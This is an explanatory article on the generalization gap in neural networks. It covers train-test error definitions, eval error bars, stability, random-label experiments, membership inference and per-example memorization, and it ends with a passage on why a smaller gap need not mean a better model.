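# The generalization gap in neural networks: what train-test differences show and where they mislead

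## Training error, test error and the gap between them

The generalization gap of a machine-learning model is the difference between its error on new data and its error on its training data. The term is used in supervised learning, where a program infers a general rule from examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them or emails that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. A neural network is one kind of rule, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs agree with the answers in the examples. People want a spam filter to sort new mail, and the gap measures how far its performance on the training emails overstates how well it will do.

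CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. Researchers train on 50,000 of the images and test on the other 10,000. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that a trained Inception-type network with about 1.6 million weights correctly classified every training image and 89.05% of the test images. Its training error was therefore zero, its test error was 10.95%, and the gap was 10.95 percentage points.

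### Risk and the three gaps

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the standard definitions from the field of that name, the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from a sample holds beyond that sample. Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ its label, the correct class. A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns a label to every possible input. A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is. Classification usually uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The data come from a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, which determines how often each combination of input and label occurs. The theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from $P$ and that $P$ does not change afterwards.

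Statistical learning theory assumes very little about the distribution $P$. It can have any shape, and the labels can be partly random. People who sort email by hand make mistakes, and a person 1.80 metres tall may be a man or a woman, so no rule that predicts sex from height is always right. The assumption that examples are drawn independently is stronger. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept it for handwritten digits from many writers but reject it for drug discovery. Tests there are expensive, and chemists choose by hand which few compounds to label, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest.

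The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With the 0-1 loss, this is the probability that $f$ mislabels the next example. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. Researchers work instead with averages over data they have. The training error is the average loss on the training sample $S$, which has $n$ examples. The test error is the average loss on a held-out sample $T$ of $m$ examples from the same distribution, which played no part in training:

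$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(f(x), y), \qquad \hat R_T(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} \ell(f(x), y).$$

In use, a network often meets data from some other distribution $Q$, for instance photographs from a different camera or a different country. Let $U$ be a test sample from $Q$. There are then three gaps to keep apart:

- The within-distribution gap is $\hat R_T(f) - \hat R_S(f)$, test error minus training error, with both samples from $P$.
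- The across-distribution gap is $\hat R_U(f) - \hat R_T(f)$, the error on test data from $Q$ minus the error on test data from $P$.
- The total gap is $\hat R_U(f) - \hat R_S(f)$, the error on test data from $Q$ minus the training error.

The total gap is the sum of the other two, because the test error on $T$ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out:

$$\hat R_U(f) - \hat R_S(f) = \big[\hat R_T(f) - \hat R_S(f)\big] + \big[\hat R_U(f) - \hat R_T(f)\big].$$

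Suppose the Inception network mislabelled 20% of the images from a new camera (the figure is invented). Its total gap would be 20 points, of which 10.95 arise within the training distribution and 9.05 from the change of camera. The split matters because networks with the same total gap may need different remedies. If a network loses 19 points between the training images and fresh images from the same source, and one more on the new camera, more images from the old camera might well help. They would help much less if it lost one point on the fresh images and 19 on the new camera. Someone who has measured only the total cannot tell these cases apart.

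Each gap here is the error on new data minus the reference error, so a positive gap means worse performance on new data. For accuracies the order is reversed, so the same gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* keeps the sign, while Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, take the absolute value, as theorists often do. Keeping the sign is useful because both the within-distribution and the across-distribution gap can be negative.

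If the risk takes the place of the test error, the result is the true gap, $\Delta(f) = R_P(f) - \hat R_S(f)$. Rearranging gives

$$R_P(f) = \hat R_S(f) + \Delta(f),$$

an identity that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls "tautological, yet important". It is tautological because it holds for any function whatever, trained or not. It is useful because it divides the labour. Training can drive $\hat R_S(f)$ down, and anyone can check how far down it has gone; whatever risk remains is the gap. It also contains a warning for anyone choosing between models, since a smaller gap lowers the risk only if the training error does not rise by as much. Under a change of distribution the identity gains one more term, the difference $R_Q(f) - R_P(f)$.

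### Test error as an estimate of risk

The measured gap equals the true gap plus an error of measurement, $\hat R_T(f) - R_P(f)$, which depends on which examples happened to land in the test set. Its typical size follows from elementary statistics. For a classifier with risk $p$, each test example is an independent trial that comes out wrong with probability $p$. The loss on one example has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average over $m$ examples has standard deviation

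$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this standard error beside every language model score, using the observed score in place of the unknown $p$. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At 90% accuracy and 10,000 test items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 points, so the interval extends about 0.6 points each way. With 500 items, the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval extends 2.6 points each way. A given network's training error is a count over a fixed sample and adds no uncertainty of this kind, so the Inception network's gap is 10.95 ± 0.6 points.

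Halving the standard error takes four times as many test items. The variance $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, and *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses this worst case to plan test set size. About 2,500 items reduce one standard error to one percentage point, and 10,000 items reduce two standard errors to one point. These figures rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds exactly at any sample size, requires roughly 15,000 items for a comparable guarantee.

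The across-distribution gap is harder to estimate precisely because it compares errors on two test sets, and their variances add. If a network has 10% error on 10,000 items from $P$ and 12% error on 500 items from $Q$, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the smaller sample. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.9 to 4.9 points. A two-point increase in error on 500 new items is therefore weak evidence that the new distribution is harder.

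The simple formula for the standard error is too optimistic when the test set is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on the central limit theorem below a few hundred items. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 items, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the risk were certainly zero. But a model with a risk of 3% makes no mistakes on 100 items with probability $0.97^{100}$, about 5%, so a perfect score is only weak evidence against a risk below 3%.

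Test items also often come in groups, so the simple formula can understate the standard error. DROP, a reading-comprehension test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. Using scores from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after allowing for the groups, against 0.44 from the simple formula. On RACE-H, another reading test, with about three questions per passage, allowing for the groups raised the standard error by only 10%.

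Both formulas account only for the choice of test items. Training again from different starting weights yields a different network, whose risk may also differ. The formulas also require a classifier that was fixed without looking at the test items, so they do not apply to training error. The training algorithm picked $f$ from a vast number of candidates because it did well on $S$. In the extreme case of a lookup table that has memorized the labels, a perfect training score carries no information about new examples.

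### Two meanings of "generalizes"

Researchers who say that a network generalizes may mean that its gap is small or that its error on new data is low. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the word in the first sense, so a classifier generalizes well if $|R_P(f) - \hat R_S(f)|$ is small, even if its error is large. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the word the same way.

A model can generalize in the sense of having a small gap without having a low test error. A program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is wrong on about 90% of both the training images and the held-out ones, so its gap is close to zero. Dive into Deep Learning describes such a fixed classifier as one that "generalizes perfectly, but fits neither the training data nor the test data". The Inception network, with its gap of 10.95 points, generalizes much worse than the cat program in this sense but is far more useful. In *A Surprising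 Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) ask "How can a network predict well without generalization?" The question makes sense only if generalization means a small gap, and they define it as the convergence of training and test performance as the training set grows.

"Generalization" can also mean low error on new data, and this use is equally accepted. The monograph *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) first says that an algorithm generalizes if the risk of its output is small, but then calls the gap "generalization error". Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* uses "generalization error" for the risk itself. Because usage varies, the only safe way to tell which quantity a source means is to check its formula.

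The small-gap meaning has its roots in the origins of the theory, in Russia in the 1960s, and above all in the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. They wanted to know when training error, which one can see, is a reliable guide to risk, which one cannot. For one classifier fixed in advance the answer is the sampling calculation above. A learning algorithm, however, searches a whole class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers and returns one with a low training error, and among many candidates some will look good on $S$ by luck. The remedy is a guarantee for all of them at once, known as uniform convergence: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample,

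$$|\hat R_S(h) - R_P(h)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Any function the algorithm then selects has a training error within $\varepsilon$ of its risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed, in a result that Sterkenburg and colleagues trace to a 1971 paper, that large enough samples guarantee this for every possible $P$ exactly when the class has finite capacity. For problems with two labels, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension measures capacity as the largest number of points to which the class can give every possible labelling. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in every possible way, so their dimension is three.

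The theorem concerns only the gap between training and test error. That was enough for its original purpose, because the algorithms it was meant for already made the training error as low as the hypothesis class allowed.

### Excess risk

The gap compares one classifier's performance on two sets of data. Excess risk is the risk of $f$ minus the risk of the best possible classifier on the same distribution. That classifier, called the Bayes classifier, gives every input its most probable label, and its risk is zero only if the input fully determines the label. The gap and excess risk are easy to confuse, especially because some authors call the gap "excess risk", as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out.

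An example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf distinguishes training error, test error and the gap between them. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and each has the label +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, regardless of its position. The Bayes classifier always answers +1 and has a risk, or expected error on new points, of 0.1. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new point the label of the closest training point. Its training error is zero because every training point is its own nearest neighbour. It errs on a new point when the point and its neighbour have different labels, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of 0.9, and its training error on a large sample is also close to 0.9, so its gap is smaller than the nearest-neighbour classifier's even though its test error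 is five times as high.

| Classifier | Training error | Risk | True gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 (Bayes) | about 0.10 | 0.10 | about 0 | 0 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Always −1 | about 0.90 | 0.90 | about 0 | 0.80 |

The best and worst classifiers in the table have the same gap. More than half of the nearest-neighbour classifier's gap of 0.18 is label noise that no classifier could have predicted. Its risk stays at about 0.18 however large the sample. Dive into Deep Learning describes the method as converging to the optimal predictor "under some mild conditions"; those conditions must exclude noise of this kind.

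A bound on the gap does yield something about excess risk, though only about part of it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split excess risk into estimation error, the distance between the chosen classifier and the best one in the class $\mathcal{H}$, and approximation error, the distance between the best one in the class and the Bayes classifier. Let $\hat h$ be the member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest training error and $h^*$ the member with the lowest risk. If every gap in the class is at most $\varepsilon$, then

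$$R_P(\hat h) \le \hat R_S(\hat h) + \varepsilon \le \hat R_S(h^*) + \varepsilon \le R_P(h^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer steps use the bound on the gap, and the middle step uses the fact that $\hat h$ has the lowest training error. So the estimation error is at most $2\varepsilon$. The argument does not involve the approximation error, so a class that contains only bad classifiers can still satisfy the bound.

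### The large-batch "generalization gap"

One line of research also uses the term "generalization gap" when comparing two ways of training. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each change to the weights from a batch of training examples. Large batches let many processors share the work, but practitioners had noticed that they tend to produce networks with lower test accuracy. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues studied this drop in accuracy in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) and called it the generalization gap.

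Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They trained each version five times from random starting points until the loss stopped improving. The largest difference in test accuracy came from a deep network on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Its test accuracy averaged 63.08% with small batches and 57.81% with large ones, a large-batch gap of 5.27 points. The within-distribution gaps, between training and test accuracy, were several times larger. Training accuracy was 99.10% with small batches and 99.57% with large ones, so those gaps were 36.02 and 41.76 points. Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference between training and test accuracy to the choice of network and set it aside as "not the focus of this study".

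The large-batch gap reflects any difference in training accuracy as well as the difference between two within-distribution gaps. For one network trained on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings, large batches lowered test accuracy by 4.57 points. The within-distribution gap grew by 2.93 of those points, from 35.97 to 38.90, and training accuracy fell by the other 1.64, from 99.99% to 98.35%.

Later papers also called the drop in test accuracy from large-batch training a generalization gap, but they disagreed about its cause. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) looked for ways to close the gap while still training with large batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports a finding that the drop comes from the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and disappears once that number is adjusted. In *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization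 Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada doubt this, citing experiments in which the drop persisted with an unlimited training budget. They suggest that large batches make the signals inside the network nearly redundant. Closing the large-batch gap would still leave most of the within-distribution gap. If the large-batch network on CIFAR-100 had matched the 63.08% test accuracy of its small-batch counterpart, its test accuracy would still have been about 36 points below its training accuracy.

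## What a gap on the same distribution measures

A network usually does better on a photograph it trained on than it would have if another photograph had replaced it in training. In expectation, the average advantage equals the within-distribution gap, which can be proved in a few lines.

### The replace-one identity

Let $A(S)$ be the function that a training algorithm $A$ produces from the sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, where each $z_i$ is an input with its label, and write $\ell(f, z)$ for the loss of $f$ on $z$. Draw one more example $z'$ from $P$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. Since $z'$ played no part in training on $S$, the expected loss on it is the expected risk:

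$$\mathbb{E}[R_P(A(S))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z')] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i)].$$

The last step only swaps the names of $z_i$ and $z'$. They are independent draws from the same distribution, so training with one and testing on the other gives the same expected loss whichever way round it is. This holds for every position $i$, so it also holds on average over the positions. Subtracting the expected training error, which is the average of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z_i)]$, gives

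$$\mathbb{E}[R_P(A(S)) - \hat R_S(A(S))] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i) - \ell(A(S), z_i)\big].$$

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* credits this result to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Each term on the right compares the loss on one example under two training runs, one that included the example and one that used a different example in its place. Both runs use $n$ examples, so the general benefit of having more data cancels. The remaining difference is the part of the model's success on $z_i$ that depends on $z_i$ having been in the training data, which is memorization.

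For the nearest-neighbour classifier in the earlier example, the loss on $z_i$ is zero when $z_i$ is in the sample and averages 0.18 when another point replaces it. The difference, 0.18, equals the gap. A classifier that always answers +1 ignores its training data, so replacing $z_i$ doesn't change the loss on it, and the expected gap is zero. If the Inception network's gap of 10.95 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is typical, being in the training set raised an image's chance of a correct label by about 11 percentage points on average.

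The identity concerns an average over training samples, and any single network's gap can lie above or below that average. The terms can be positive or negative, so an example that training made harder would offset one that the network memorized. The proof also requires independent draws. If the data contain near-copies of the same photograph, $z_i$ and $z'$ are no longer interchangeable.

The average over positions also matters because some algorithms weight some positions more than others. *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"* (Perlaza, 2026) repairs a set of exact formulas for the expected gap that relied on all positions looking alike once the trained model is known. The counterexample is an algorithm that adds one number if the first example is positive and a different number if the second is, so one can tell from the resulting model which of the two was positive. Replacing the separate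 positions with their average restores the formulas.

### Stability

A training algorithm is stable if changing one training example changes its output only a little. The right-hand side of the identity is one measure of this, called average stability. So proving that an algorithm is stable on average also proves that its expected gap is small, and vice versa. But average stability depends on the unknown distribution $P$, so theorists have mostly worked with stricter notions of stability that they can bound analytically.

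The strictest common one is uniform stability, due to Bousquet and Elisseeff. It is the largest change in loss that a single replacement can cause, over all training samples, all replacements and all test examples:

$$\bar\varepsilon = \sup_{S,\,i,\,z',\,z} \big|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z)\big|.$$

Each term of the identity is a special case with $z = z_i$, so the expected gap is at most $\bar\varepsilon$. But one unusual sample can make the bound uninformative. Under the 0-1 loss, $\bar\varepsilon = 1$ for a deterministic algorithm if replacing a single training example ever changes one of its predictions from right to wrong.

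Smoother losses allow a better bound. Hardt, Recht and Singer analysed stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. If the loss changes with the weights at a rate of at most $L$, step $t$ has size $\alpha_t$, and there are $n$ training examples, the expected gap is at most $\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_t \alpha_t$. This bound falls with more data and rises with longer training. However, the loss of a deep network is not convex, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, note that analytical stability bounds are vacuous even for small networks.

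Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute stability instead. They use software that tracks every set of weights training could reach if one example were swapped, which gives a guaranteed limit on the change in loss. A certificate for one dataset does not bound the expected gap, which is an average over datasets, so they also certify what happens when several examples change at once. From the rate at which stability worsens, they derive a bound that holds with high probability. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones with the same guarantee. The largest models they consider are classification layers fine-tuned on top of a large language model, which is far from certifying the training of the language model itself.

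A less rigorous approach is to train many networks and measure how their predictions vary. In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, Johnson and Zhang (2023) measured how much the average prediction on unlabelled images changed between training sets (instability) and how much predictions differed between runs on the same set (inconsistency). For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained eight networks on each of four separate sets of 4,000 images. The sum of instability and inconsistency rose and fell with the gap across architectures, batch sizes and training lengths, provided the last steps of training added little randomness. When those steps added more, a larger learning rate raised inconsistency even where the gap was the same. Inconsistency alone tracked the gap almost as well as the sum did. This means much of what they measured is sensitivity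 to chance in training rather than to the data.

### Least squares with fixed inputs

In linear regression we can calculate every quantity in the identity. Suppose we fit a model with $p = 20$ parameters to $n = 100$ points. The labels are $y = X\beta + \epsilon$, where $X$ is a fixed table of inputs and the noise $\epsilon$ is independent across points with variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. Least squares chooses the parameters that minimize squared error on the training labels. Its fitted values are $\hat y = Hy$, where $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ projects the vector of 100 labels onto the 20-dimensional space of predictions the model can make.

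The fit absorbs the part of the noise that lies in those 20 dimensions and leaves the part in the other 80. The expected training error is therefore

$$\sigma^2\Big(1 - \frac{p}{n}\Big) = 0.8.$$

Now draw fresh labels at the same inputs. The new noise contributes 1, and the old noise that the fit absorbed is now simply an error, which contributes another $p/n$:

$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{p}{n}\Big) = 1.2.$$

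The gap is $2\sigma^2 p/n = 0.4$. Half of it arises because training error understates the noise variance (0.8 against 1), and half because fitting the noise makes predictions worse (1.2 against 1). If the inputs were also new, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the test error would be slightly higher, about 1.25, because some of them would fall where the training data are sparse.

The replace-one identity holds here for each point, with a fresh label in place of the old one. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ of $H$, called the leverage of point $i$, is how much the fitted value at $i$ changes when that point's label changes by one unit. The expected loss on a label is $1 - h_{ii}$ if the label was used in the fit and $1 + h_{ii}$ if another label was used in its place. The difference is $2h_{ii}$, and since the leverages sum to 20, the average difference is 0.4. But leverages can be very uneven.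 A point far from all the others might have a leverage of 0.9, which means the fit has nearly memorized its label, and the expected loss is 0.1 on that label and 1.9 on a fresh one.

If the true relationship is curved and the model is linear, the lack of fit adds the same amount to the training and test errors, so the gap stays at 0.4.

### Fitting random labels

A linear model with 20 parameters can fit only a fifth of the noise in 100 labels. To find out how much noise a deep network can fit, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the training images with random ones, then trained standard networks. They kept the images, architecture and training settings the same. A random label is unrelated to its image, so a network can fit the label only by memorizing it.

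The experiment used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The accuracies below, in percent, come from runs without explicit regularization, the usual techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The multilayer perceptron is a plain network with three layers of 512 units and no structure designed for images.

| Network and data | True labels: training / test | Gap | Random labels: training / test | Gap |
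|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 85.75 | 14.25 | 100 / 9.78 | 90.22 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 76.07 | 23.93 | 99.82 / 9.86 | 89.96 |
| Multilayer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 100 / 52.39 | 47.61 | 100 / 10.48 | 89.52 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 / 59.80 | 39.73 | 95.20 / 0.11 | 95.09 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on completely random labels, test accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because the labels had no relation to the images. Training accuracy hardly fell, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomized, training error was zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. The networks learned the signal that remained in the labels and memorized the random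 ones.

These results concern capacity. A bound based on uniform convergence can guarantee a small gap only if the class of functions cannot fit arbitrary labels, and these networks can. The usual measure of that ability is Rademacher complexity, the average agreement between random labels and the best-fitting function in the class. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound does not usefully limit the gap. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 data they used, 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, and their Inception network had 1,649,402.

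Uniform stability fails for a related reason. It is a worst case over all training samples, including randomly labelled ones, so it has the same value for an algorithm whether the labels are real or random. It therefore cannot explain why the gap is 14 points with real labels and 90 with random ones. Any explanation of the smaller gap has to involve the data as well as the network. The older bounds still hold, but they can be numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

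A network that can memorize everything does not necessarily do so on real data. When trained on the true labels, the same Inception network correctly classified 85.75% of images it had never seen. Memorization, as the identity defines it, accounted for only about 14 points of its perfect training score.

### Guessing who was in the training set

If a model behaves differently on its training examples than on other examples, someone with access to the model can use the difference to try to tell whether a particular record was in its training data. This is called a membership inference attack, and it can seriously breach privacy, for instance if everyone in the training data had the same illness.

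*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines membership inference as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same distribution, and the attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is the rate of "member" guesses on members minus the rate on non-members. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attacker.

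The simplest attack is to guess "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Suppose training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 90%. The attacker is then right about every member, but right about only the 10% of non-members that the model misclassifies. On a balanced set the attack succeeds

$$\tfrac12(1.00) + \tfrac12(0.10) = 0.55$$

of the time, or 55%. Its advantage is $1.00 - 0.90 = 0.10$, which is exactly the gap. Yeom and colleagues prove this equality in general for the 0-1 loss. Against the Inception network trained on random labels, the same attack would be right about 95% of the time.

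A large gap therefore guarantees that the model leaks information about which records it was trained on. An attack that succeeds 55% of the time is weak, though, and hardly ever identifies anyone with confidence. A small gap does not guarantee privacy, because the gap is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. Yeom and colleagues demonstrate this with a rigged training procedure. For each training record, it adds a few artificial records computed from the real one with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can query the model on these artificial records to test for membership. In their experiments with image networks, the attacker recovered membership whatever the size of the gap, and the networks lost very little accuracy.

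Real protection has to limit each record's influence directly. Differential privacy does this by requiring that replacing one record change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. Yeom and colleagues show that this limits any attacker's advantage to at most $e^{\epsilon} - 1$. Since the simple attack's advantage equals the expected gap, the gap has the same limit, which is about 10.5 points when $\epsilon = 0.1$. Ordinary regularization is not a dependable substitute. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, prove that in linear regression with more parameters than data points and Gaussian data, a standard penalty on large weights makes membership inference easier.

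### Diagnosing underfitting and overfitting

Practitioners use training and test error to decide what to try next. High training error suggests underfitting, which can happen when the model is too small, training stopped too early, or the inputs lack the information needed. Low training error with high test error suggests overfitting, and the usual advice is to collect more data or regularize more. The least-squares formula supports collecting more data. Going from 100 to 400 points reduces the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, with training error rising to 0.95 and the error on fresh labels falling to 1.05.

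This reading of the gap assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and share no items, and that the test set is large enough and was not used to choose the model.

One also needs an idea of the lowest achievable error. In the earlier example with 10% label noise, the best possible classifier has a training error of about 10%, and a larger model could go lower only by memorizing noise. Some models that fit every label still predict very well, so zero training error is not in itself a sign of trouble.

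Even when these conditions hold, more data or more regularization can be the wrong remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron to perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found a gap of almost 48 points, the usual sign of overfitting. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised its test accuracy only from 52.39% to 53.35%. The Inception network, with about as many weights and no regularization, reached 85.75%. The perceptron's main problem was an architecture badly suited to images, which no one could have inferred from its training and test errors alone.

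Kinds of regularization also differ widely in their effect. Weight decay raised the Inception network's test accuracy by 0.28 points, while training on randomly cropped copies of the images raised it by 3.56. On ImageNet, such altered copies raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 72.95%. They work partly as extra data, because the network learns from them that a shifted cat is still a cat. More data and regularization, the two standard remedies, are therefore less distinct than the usual advice suggests.

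### Memorization example by example

An average gap of 11 points could mean that the network memorized 11% of its training images completely and the rest not at all, or that each image gained 11 points from being there. To tell these apart one needs a score for each example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it as

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } S] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } S \text{ without } z_i],$$

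where $h$ is the trained classifier and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only if it has trained on it. The definition removes the example without replacing it, so the expected average score equals the expected test error after training on $n-1$ examples minus the expected training error on $n$. (The lemma in the paper prints the two errors in the reverse order.) For large $n$ this is practically the gap.

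Feldman argues that a good learner may need to memorize some training examples. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations that differ in species, pose and background. In a long-tailed distribution, a few of these are common and very many are rare, so a training set contains many examples that are the only one of their kind. Some come from subpopulations that make up about $1/n$ of the data, and memorizing such an example helps the model get similar cases right later. Others are outliers that will never recur, and memorizing them doesn't help. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two from a single example, so to get the rare cases right it also has to memorize outliers and some mislabelled examples.

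Failing to fit rare training examples can raise the error substantially. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $k$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, an algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

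Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on real images. They trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, because removing each example in turn and retraining would have taken millions of runs. For each image, they compared the accuracy of the networks trained on it with that of the networks trained without it, and used the difference as a memorization score. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 for removing equally many images at random, even though many of the memorized images were mislabelled or ambiguous.

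Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which one memorized training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image of the same class. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images appeared in only one pair. When they removed the training images in the pairs, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall test accuracy fell by 2.54 points, of which 2.38 came from the affected images, so the benefit of memorizing was almost entirely limited to a few test images that resembled the memorized ones.

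Some of that benefit is an artefact of the dataset. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series, and these made up nearly all of the strongest pairs. A network that recognizes a near-copy has not learned much about rare examples. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar things in different photographs.

Near-duplicates also distort the scores. If a copy stays in the training set, removing the original changes little, so the score is low even though the model may have memorized the content. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that records with near-duplicates had an average influence on their own predictions of 0.495, against 1.410 for unique records, but could be easier to extract from the model. The gap likewise understates memorization when the test set contains copies of training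 items, as happens with memorized benchmark questions.

It remains unclear how much memorization is necessary in practice. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) expresses doubt that the theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that an algorithm that memorizes its training data has a compressed variant that does not, with comparable generalization error. But that result concerns whether an adversary can recognize whole training examples from the model, so it does not directly contradict Feldman's claim about the labels of rare cases. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

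A design choice can increase both useful and useless memorization. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, batch normalization, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network, raised the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.00% to 85.75%. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that, when 10% of the labels were wrong, networks with batch normalization depended consistently and strongly on the mislabelled examples, more than networks without it did.

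Limiting memorization raises error more for some groups than for others. Feldman compares two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Capping every example's memorization score at one half would narrow the train-test gap, but it would raise the larger group's error by about 1.5 points and the smaller group's by about 3.5.

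## Why the smallest gap need not mark the best model

In Feldman's example of two groups, a cap on memorization narrows the gap but raises the error on both groups. Anyone who ranked the two models by gap would choose the capped one, which is worse.

### The ranking argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's test error is its training error plus its gap.
2. Model B has a smaller gap than model A.
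3. So model B has a lower test error than model A.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because test error has two parts and the second premise compares only one of them. Subtracting the identity for A from the identity for B gives

$$\hat R_T(B) - \hat R_T(A) = \big[\hat R_S(B) - \hat R_S(A)\big] + \big[\text{gap}(B) - \text{gap}(A)\big].$$

If the training errors are equal, the first bracket is zero and the conclusion follows. If they differ, B is better only when its extra training error is less than the amount by which its gap is smaller than A's.

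Suppose model A has 2% training error and 10% test error, and model B has 14% and 15%. B's gap is only 1 point, compared with 8 for A, but its training error is 12 points higher, so its test error is still higher. On 1,000 new items, B makes about 150 mistakes and A about 100. B's small gap does mean that its training error was a much better estimate of its test error than A's was, but you don't need that estimate once you have the test error.

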